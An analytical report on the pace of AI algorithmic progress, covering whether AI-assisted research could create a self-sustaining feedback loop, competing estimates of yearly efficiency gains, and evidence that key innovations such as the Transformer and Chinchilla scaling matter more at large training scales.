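These reasons all suggest that the true gain is below 9%, but the threshold could be lower too. The return of 1 assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year, a 2024 estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 10x a year that includes later stages of training. With that estimate, if research inputs still grew 3x a year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a 9% gain would already make the feedback loop strong enough.

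Counting more inputs raises the threshold again. The 3x growth in research inputs leaves out spending on AI assistants. If that spending is now a substantial share of inputs, then inputs have grown faster than that and the return to research is lower. The calculation also assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling training compute, which may not be true at every scale.

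The gain per point could also have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 9 of the 16 points, the recent gain per point would already be at the threshold. So the calculation is weak evidence that the feedback loop is not self-sustaining yet, and it gives little reason to expect the loop to stay that way.

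Some direct evidence also suggests that extra AI labour soon stops helping. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors could keep speeding up the training at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1%. This was a single run on one task, and more capable models may keep finding improvements for longer.

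AI may also help with only some parts of an algorithm. If two processes each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth, in which the condition holds for a while and then fails.

### More capable AI and cheaper AI

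Tadepalli argues that most models of this feedback loop treat quality and quantity as interchangeable. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the same assumption, many copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

His alternative divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute can do on those tasks. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, even if most people would call it more capable.

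Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both rise fast enough. If AI labour becomes very cheap but can do only half of the tasks, the half left to humans limits the pace of research. In Tadepalli's baseline, even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output only about sixfold. If AI can do nearly every task but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips provide no more labour than before, and that labour is spread over more tasks.

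In the efficiency part of the calibration, AI becomes about 2.5x more efficient at fixed tasks each year, while research staff at leading developers grow about 2.4x. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required value of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability part uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These estimates give a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

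The method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of their own productivity, but it includes few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects can take months, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of the work of choosing and interpreting experiments.

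When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its return is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

Tadepalli's results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, even though Tadepalli's 1.07 is above the threshold and their 9% is below it. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop sustains itself now, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued. Both could be right if AI does too little of the research today to sustain the loop but will later do most of it.

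Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, which is used to run trained models as researchers. It leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and he doesn't examine whether a shortage of training compute could stop progress. The model therefore can't settle the argument with people who think algorithmic progress depends on hardware, because they are mostly concerned about experiments and large training runs.

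The omission appears to matter. In one of his alternative estimates, counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth of inputs to about 3.2x a year, which reduces the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. At that return, progress would slow down however many tasks AI could do.

### What developers report about their own research

The most recent figures on research automation come from AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) reports that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

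According to Tadepalli, Anthropic built the measure by dividing its work on models into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it has published only totals.

Even so, 26% is well short of what the feedback loop would need for very rapid progress. If Claude could do only that share of tasks, unlimited AI labour would slightly more than double research output in Tadepalli's model. The speed of the change matters more for his condition, and the share of tasks that Claude doesn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. If software accounts for 46% of that fall, the capability return is about 0.8 rather than 3.45. Two data points can't overturn his estimate, particularly as leading a task may be a stricter standard than being able to do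 it. But they make it look less certain that capability is above the threshold.

Anthropic's other measures are harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, especially when AI makes code easy to write. A more relevant result is that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

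OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This is consistent with AI adding to research labour without yet replacing the people who direct it.

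### Before the loop sustains itself

Even a weak feedback loop makes algorithmic progress fade more slowly. The table shows what the idea-production equation implies if a developer's chips and staff stop growing for five years. Efficiency initially grows 3x a year, and the exponents λ and β are both 1.

| Research effort gained per ECI point | Efficiency gain over five years | Yearly growth at the end |
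|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5x | 1.2x |
| 9% | 16x | 1.4x |
| 15%, the threshold | 243x | 3x |

At 9%, AI assistance more than doubles the total gain, but progress still slows sharply. A forecaster who extends the 3x trend through a complete halt in compute and hiring therefore assumes that the feedback loop has reached the threshold.

A milder slowdown is easier to offset. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weight and have both been growing 3x a year, and compute growth then falls to 1.7x. Efficiency can keep growing 3x a year if effective research labour grows 5.2x a year. If hiring continues to expand the workforce 3x a year, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by 1.7 each year.

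If Anthropic's fourfold uplift built up over the 14 months after Claude Code appeared, it amounts to about 3.3x a year, which would be enough. METR's survey range amounts to roughly 1.3x to 1.7x a year, so only the top of that range would be enough. But both gains came while training compute was growing quickly. If about half of the improvement in models came from extra compute, a compute slowdown would also slow the growth of AI labour. The calculation also assumes that additional labour can fairly easily replace missing experiments, which supporters of the hardware view deny.

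A constant trend is therefore a less natural assumption than it seems, even if AI labour is important, because it holds only if AI labour happens to replace the lost compute growth almost exactly. Algorithmic progress would slow if AI labour contributed less than that and accelerate if it contributed more.

If the reported productivity gains are real, algorithmic progress should already be speeding up, because compute hasn't slowed yet. On the same equal-weight assumption, Anthropic's figure implies that efficiency growth would rise from 3x towards 5.4x a year. Public data can't yet confirm or rule out such a rise, since outside estimates of training compute have been unreliable for models released since 2024.

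## How fast AI algorithms are improving

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. The compute needed for a given capability halves about every 18 months at the low end and every two months at the high end. Part of this spread comes from researchers measuring different things. The rest comes from a statistical problem that more data of the same kind would not solve.

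### Current estimates

The usual baseline is 3x a year, an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Whitfill and colleagues calculated about 3.5x from METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated 6x for the most capable models of their time and 9x for the most efficient ones. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave about 10x as his personal best guess for all of training. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities fell, and got 16x or 60x depending on how it averaged the results.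 The lowest figure comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), which studied the NanoGPT training competition.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Period | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | Statistical model | 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training | Growth in time horizon, less the part due to compute | 2019–2025 | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
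| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Pretraining and some post-training | Growth in benchmark results, less the part due to compute | 2023–2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Pretraining and some post-training | As above | 2023–2025 | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All of training | Judgement from published estimates | Recent years | 10x | 2x to 50x |
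| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | Falling compute at each level of capability | 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Gundlach | Pretraining one small model on fixed data | Competition records | 2019–2026 | 1.6x | Not given |

The ranges in the first two rows are 95% confidence intervals, and the first comes from a later recalculation on newer data. Anson Ho's and MIRI's ranges are 80% intervals that reflect their own judgement, and MIRI's overall guess is 20x. Still, every range includes all rates from 3x to 37x.

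*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the baseline with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year, and a study of falling AI prices found about 3x. These figures support the baseline less than they seem to, because Amodei's is a guess and the study's concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

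### Separating algorithms from compute

Developers have usually improved their algorithms and increased their training compute at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose compute doubles twice a year and the best model's score on some test rises 12 points a year. Every row below fits that history perfectly.

| Points gained per doubling of compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from algorithms | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
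|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2x |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4x |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16x |

In the last row, algorithms add 8 points a year. It would take four doublings of compute to add as much, so efficiency grows 16x a year. A regression on these scores can't distinguish between the rows. With real data, noise and the few models that depart from the trend determine which row fits best.

The estimate also depends heavily on how many points each doubling of compute adds. Reducing that number from 4 to 2 raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress from 2x to 16x, because algorithms get credit for more points and each point represents more compute.

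Two models that differed only in compute would help show which row is right, whereas more models on the same trend wouldn't. If a developer trained the two models with the same methods and data, and the one with twice the compute scored 3 points higher, only the middle row would fit that result.

Ho and colleagues apply this idea to real models. They first needed a measure of capability that covered several years, since most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the same method as the ECI but different units. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and predicts the model's score from the gap between the two. This let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

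They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Meta released each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, which it had trained with one recipe. Within a generation b should be the same, so the slope of a line through the different sizes gives k. The average over three generations was 0.168.

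Knowing k makes it possible to subtract the contribution of compute from every model's capability, which leaves b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the estimate is 6x a year. Progress was about 9x a year among the models with the highest b of their time, whether or not they were also the most capable. That may be closer to the pace of the best available methods, since a model can also set a capability record through a very large training run.

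The weakness of this approach is that k comes from only twelve models, four in each generation.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain a year, most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that Meta trained the Llama 3 models on the same amount of text regardless of size, which could explain part of the result. The largest models probably got less out of their extra compute than they would have in a better-balanced training run. That would make the estimate of k too low and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high.

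Other ways of estimating k from much the same data give very different results. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line through all the models with known compute, k rose to 0.22 and the rate for the most capable models fell to 2.7x. When they ran an ordinary regression on compute and release date, the rate was about 20x.

The single line has a known bias because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Its 95% interval of 1.1x to 6.5x is much narrower than the main method's 1x to 50x because it uses more models. The interval doesn't account for the bias, so its narrowness is not a good reason for a forecaster to prefer this estimate.

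Whitfill and colleagues face the same difficulty with time horizons. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If that is right, a horizon that doubles every seven months implies that effective compute grows about 14x a year. Training compute grew about 4x a year, so algorithms would have contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5x. If the true value were 0.35%, algorithms would have contributed nearly 8x a year.

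The 2024 baseline has a related problem. Its statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. The model would overestimate the contribution of compute if the developers with the most compute also had the best algorithms, and underestimate it if developers with little compute had them. Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting error could be large in either direction, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this objection is potentially devastating to his own study.

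### Catching up with an existing capability

One way to avoid estimating k is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. This measures catch-up progress, which matters for predicting how soon a smaller developer could reproduce today's best model.

MIRI used an index that averages ten benchmarks and tracked the compute needed to reach score thresholds five points apart. The median decline across thresholds was 16x a year. An average weighted towards thresholds with more data gave 57x, which MIRI rounds to 60x.

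The higher number depends heavily on one threshold. At a score of 45, the fitted rate was about 30,000x a year, based on models released within seven months of one another. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. MIRI acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of about 3,000x a year at that threshold, but removing the whole threshold lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x.

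Ho and colleagues tried the same kind of measurement as a check on their main result. They found rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and considered the method unreliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if extended over a year.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to push these rates up. The method selects the model with the least compute, so it is likely to select one whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of about 200x until its author found mistakes in the data. The method also leaves out many proprietary models because their developers don't disclose compute.

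The median is more believable, and a comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports fast catch-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the earlier Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and MIRI notes that it costs more to use despite its smaller size, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training.

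People who disagree about the method may still expect similar results. MIRI predicted that the compute needed to match one efficient DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold over the following year. A reader who had called the method unreliable predicted about 13-fold, but warned that this measure would overstate algorithmic progress.

### Progress at the frontier

Forecasts of new capabilities depend on frontier progress, meaning the gains that better methods bring to the best models at a given amount of compute. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require knowing what older methods would have achieved at a scale where nobody used them.

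Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can train on the output of a stronger model and already knows that the goal is achievable. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth more there.

The capability data make 60x a year look implausible for the frontier. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. With their average value of k, a 60x gain in algorithmic efficiency would by itself add 0.69 units, more than the whole improvement, which also includes the effect of training compute growing 4x to 5x a year. With the low k from Llama 3.1, the data would allow a gain of about 20x. The 16x median is therefore possible at the frontier, but only if compute raises capability much less than the other two Llama generations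 suggest.

Using 60x in a forecast that multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency would confuse how fast the compute needed for old capabilities falls with how fast new capabilities arrive.

### Post-training and better data

Some of the higher estimates include improvements that the 2024 baseline leaves out. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more compute. Anthropic has informally estimated, without explaining how, that post-training improves about 3x a year. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3x a year, and the gains were independent, the total would be 9x, close to Ho's guess of 10x. This is weak support for that guess, because there is little evidence for either the post-training estimate or the independence of the gains.

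Developers also rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. An estimate that includes the gains from post-training but not the compute overstates efficiency. MIRI believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models it studied. If so, the error would be small for those models, but it could be larger for models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of compute for post-training.

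Better data is another source of the measured gains, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts it as algorithmic progress. In his essay, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved nearly a millionfold between them, but the two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks most of it may come from data and from innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow.

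Developers have moved from training on poorly filtered web pages towards carefully selected text and material that other models generate, and they spend heavily on this newer data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Training a model on another model's output can save a great deal of compute if the other model already exists. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, a gain of over 30x for anyone who already had BERT. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT first, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. The gain therefore doesn't show that BERT itself could have been trained with less compute.

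Gundlach doubts that better data explains most of the progress. His main evidence is the NanoGPT competition, whose entrants must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text using the same data and a model of roughly the same size, so improvements in data can't contribute. He extends the record back to the original GPT-2 and finds a roughly 30-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6x a year. Including better data and better use of data raises the gain to about 300-fold, or 2.2x a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall over the same years in the training time needed to match GPT-2, or about 2.5x a year.

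Most of the extra tenfold gain in Gundlach's estimate may not come from better text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark using under 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 about ten times on the same text, while Karpathy used more varied text and went through it once. Gundlach suspects that data quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 over five years, or only about 1.15x to 1.3x a year.

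These results come from small models on simple language tests. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Developers can collect or generate training material that closely resembles these problems, which would improve scores much more than general text does.

Such gains are a problem for forecasts because they may not carry over to other work. Suppose better data cuts the compute needed to learn mathematics tenfold one year and does the same for programming the next. An estimate based on whichever skill improved most each year would show a 100-fold gain over two years, although each skill had improved only tenfold. Forecasters can safely multiply yearly rates only to the extent that the improvements help with the same capabilities.

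### Using an uncertain rate in a forecast

Uncertainty about the split between compute and algorithms matters less if both trends continue. In the 12-point example, all three rows give another 12 points next year. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the rows give 8, 9 and 10 points. Someone who believes in fast algorithmic progress therefore expects a compute slowdown to reduce overall progress less.

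So a forecaster also can't reduce the algorithmic rate just because the measurements are poor. If they start from the middle row and cut algorithmic growth from 4x to 2x, but still assume that each doubling of compute adds 3 points, their model gives 9 points a year for a period in which scores rose by 12. To fit the past again, they would have to assume that each doubling adds 4 points, which returns the forecast to 12 points a year for as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate.

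Anyone who forecasts a lower total therefore needs a reason to think the future will differ from the past or that the scores exaggerated real progress. Cotra's model was less constrained because its compute requirement came mostly from biology.

Benchmark scores probably exaggerate progress somewhat, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing models on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and on benchmarks whose results they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This supports at most a small downward adjustment to benchmark gains, though the comparison can't show whether benchmarks in general resemble real work.

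Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate of 3.5x is less than twice the bottom of their range but only about a tenth of the top. Most of the statistical uncertainty is therefore on the high side, so the wide ranges don't favour a lower rate either. This isn't a strong reason to forecast faster progress, because some of the highest results depend on a low value of compute that may be a quirk of the Llama 3.1 models.

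About 5x a year seems a reasonable central estimate for frontier progress across all of training, with a range from 2x to 20x. The first two Llama generations suggest 4x or 5x, but the true rate could be higher because of post-training that the data don't cover, or lower because of tuning to benchmarks. The evidence is too limited to rule out the 3x baseline or Ho's 10x as the central estimate.

If a forecast has a fixed compute requirement, this range has a limited effect on the date. With training compute growing 4x a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 3.3 years if algorithms improve 2x a year, 2.3 years at 5x and 1.6 years at 20x, so a tenfold difference in the algorithmic rate changes the wait by a factor of about two.

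## Whether efficiency gains depend on training scale

Some training methods may save a much larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. Their gains would grow only as long as developers kept scaling up their training runs. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same pace.

This coupling takes effect immediately because it depends only on the size of the next training run. The one in the idea-production equation instead works through experimental compute and takes months to have much effect.

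### How a gain can grow without a new discovery

On a graph of model error against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, each training method produces a roughly straight line that slopes downwards. Some innovations lower the line without changing its slope, so their compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so their gain depends on the size of the training run.

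Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well at 10^18 FLOP, but the old method's error halves with every 1,000-fold increase in compute, while the new method's halves with every 100-fold increase.

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Error, relative to the first row | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 | 10^18 | 1x |
| 10^20 | 1/2 | 10^21 | 10x |
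| 10^22 | 1/4 | 10^24 | 100x |
| 10^24 | 1/8 | 10^27 | 1,000x |

No new algorithms are discovered between the first row and the last. But if training compute grows 4x a year, the new method's advantage doubles every year, and anyone comparing the latest models with the old method would report that algorithms were improving 2x a year. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the reported rate would fall to 1.4x. If training runs stopped growing, the reported improvement would stop too, though developers would keep the advantage they already had.

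The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which method is the reference. In this example, the rate is zero if the new method is the reference. A forecaster can use either method, but has to use the same one when estimating how much extra compute improves performance. Today's models already gain more from extra compute than the older method did, so a forecaster who estimates the effect of compute from today's models, and then adds a rate of algorithmic progress measured against a much older method, counts part of the improvement twice.

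### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the usual 3x baseline, estimated that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5x a year. The estimate came from a statistical model of published results, so it does not show which innovations produced most of the gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for efficiency gains by experiment. They began with ablations, removing one component at a time from a Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

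No single component gave a gain as large as 2x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the normalization step from after each layer to before it. This step keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A modern optimizer gave a gain of 1.67x, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44x, and a newer activation function 1.17x. The choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

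Multiplying gains measured one change at a time gives too high a total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate losses gave 3.55-fold. They suspect that modern components work best together, so replacing just one with an older version causes an unusually large loss. Estimates of progress that combine gains from separate papers may be too high for the same reason.

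The team then compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes. No model can reach a loss of zero because text is partly unpredictable, and they put the lowest achievable loss at 1.9.

| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needed |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9x |
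| Loss of 4.4 | 29x |
| Typical training compute in 2017, extrapolated | 77x |

According to the fitted curves, ten times more compute brings a Transformer about 19% closer to the floor and an LSTM about 14% closer. The LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the Transformer's progress, so the compute gap between them widens about 2.4x with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

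Later improvements to the Transformer did not have this effect. The curve for a modern Transformer is almost parallel to the curve for one without the four newer components. Transformers trained with the old optimizer also improved with scale at nearly the same rate as those trained with the new one.

The other change that depended on scale was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the difference in efficiency. The two rules are almost equally efficient at around 10^19 FLOP, but Chinchilla's is 3.7 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7 times more efficient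 at 10^23. The gain came from correcting a mistake that wasted a larger share of compute in larger training runs. It applies only to developers who had followed the older rule, and for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developer used.

The table shows the efficiency gains from these changes at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's estimate of the typical compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
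|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the logarithmic gain, and both became more valuable as developers scaled up. The total is equivalent to about 2.1x a year. Most of the 2.6x in the third row comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The team took that gain from other studies and assumed it was the same at every scale.

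At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, algorithms became only about 20 times more efficient over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in ten years. On this evidence, algorithms improved much faster than hardware only for developers who also made their training runs much larger.

### How far the curves were extended

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The largest run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 figures depend on the curves staying straight over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. The 7.9x and 29x gaps come from within or close to the tested range, but the 352x and 3,360x gaps are extrapolations.

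Small errors in slope greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. This range includes the original estimate of 22,000x, so the experiments don't rule it out.

The 88% share is more robust than the total. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every version of this test. Even if the missing part of the 22,000x, a factor of about 6.5, came entirely from innovations that work equally well at every scale, the two changes would still account for 72% of the gain. There may also be no missing part, because the bias that Parker Whitfill identified in the original study could have inflated its estimate about tenfold. Correcting for that would put the estimate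 below 3,360x.

A more serious doubt is that the LSTM may have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might reduce the difference in slope. Similarly, an older optimizer long seemed much worse than a newer one for training Transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap with different settings. Previous research on whether architecture affects the slope is also divided. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, while other studies found that changing the architecture made little difference.

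Still, the direction is probably right, since developers moved to Transformers as they scaled up and have not gone back. The size of the Transformer's advantage at the frontier is much less certain, because nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

### Which innovations need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 study, sorts major innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations bring similar benefits at low and high compute. Compute-dependent innovations help a great deal at high compute but little at low compute, and the study found that some made models worse in small experiments. The classes describe the amount of compute at which a method helps, which may be far from the amount its inventors were using when they thought of it. The study treats the distinction as a matter of degree and sets no fixed threshold between low and high compute.

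The compute-dependent class contains the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention, which lets a model process long texts without comparing every token with every earlier one. The compute-independent class includes rotary position encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer. In tests on two small language models, the compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent ones did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and about the same in the larger one.

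Those tests, like the ablations, indicate that small training runs have gained fairly little from any one change. They are weaker evidence about large runs, because no compute-dependent method got clearly ahead of the baseline. The evidence that such methods help at scale comes mainly from published comparisons. The study's estimate for the Transformer, 20x to 50x, is based on the translation experiments in the paper that introduced the architecture. The smaller version matched the best competing single model with about 23 times less compute, and the larger version matched a combination of several models with about 52 times less. Because the two versions were compared with different systems, the larger version's greater advantage is weak evidence that the gain depends on scale.

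Some of the sorting also relies on judgement. Sparse attention, for example, counts as compute-dependent mainly because it is most useful for extremely long texts, which usually take a lot of compute to process. This argument is reasonable, but measuring the gain at several scales would give stronger evidence.

The two studies disagree about whether the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a constant 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports classifying it as compute-dependent, citing one estimate of a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20x at 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both cases the gain kept growing with compute. If the gain does depend on compute, the 88% share is too low.

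Much less is known about the later stages of training, which the LSTM experiments left out. Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the gain from this probably depends on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. Forethought considers this evidence suggestive but says that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

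Gains from better data could instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The highest current estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from data and post-training, and how these gains depend on scale is largely unknown, so the 88% share should not be applied to those estimates.

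### Turning to smaller training runs

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic quality A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only until algorithmic efficiency (A) reaches the level of training compute (T). With compute at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. In this case, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms from automated research would achieve little until developers had the compute to use it.

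They don't claim that AI works this way. Their alternative explanation is that researchers favoured large-scale methods because compute was growing, and could change direction if that growth stopped. Economists call this directed technical change.

Cunningham and colleagues support the argument with a thought experiment. Researchers could in principle already know designs that would produce superintelligence if run with far more compute than anyone has. They don't, and one likely reason is that they would gain little from looking for methods they couldn't run or test. The methods researchers know therefore reflect the compute they had or expected to have soon.

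This is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law of nature, but it doesn't show that equally large gains are available in small runs. Researchers may have looked for large-scale methods because those offer the best improvements. If so, they would find smaller gains if they looked for small-scale methods instead.

Larger runs also make some discoveries easier. An innovation that gives a 1.2x gain in a small experiment can be hard to distinguish from a well-tuned version of the old method. According to Forethought, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x at 2026 scale, so someone would almost certainly have noticed. Researchers with constant compute would have to rely more on judgement about which small differences matter.

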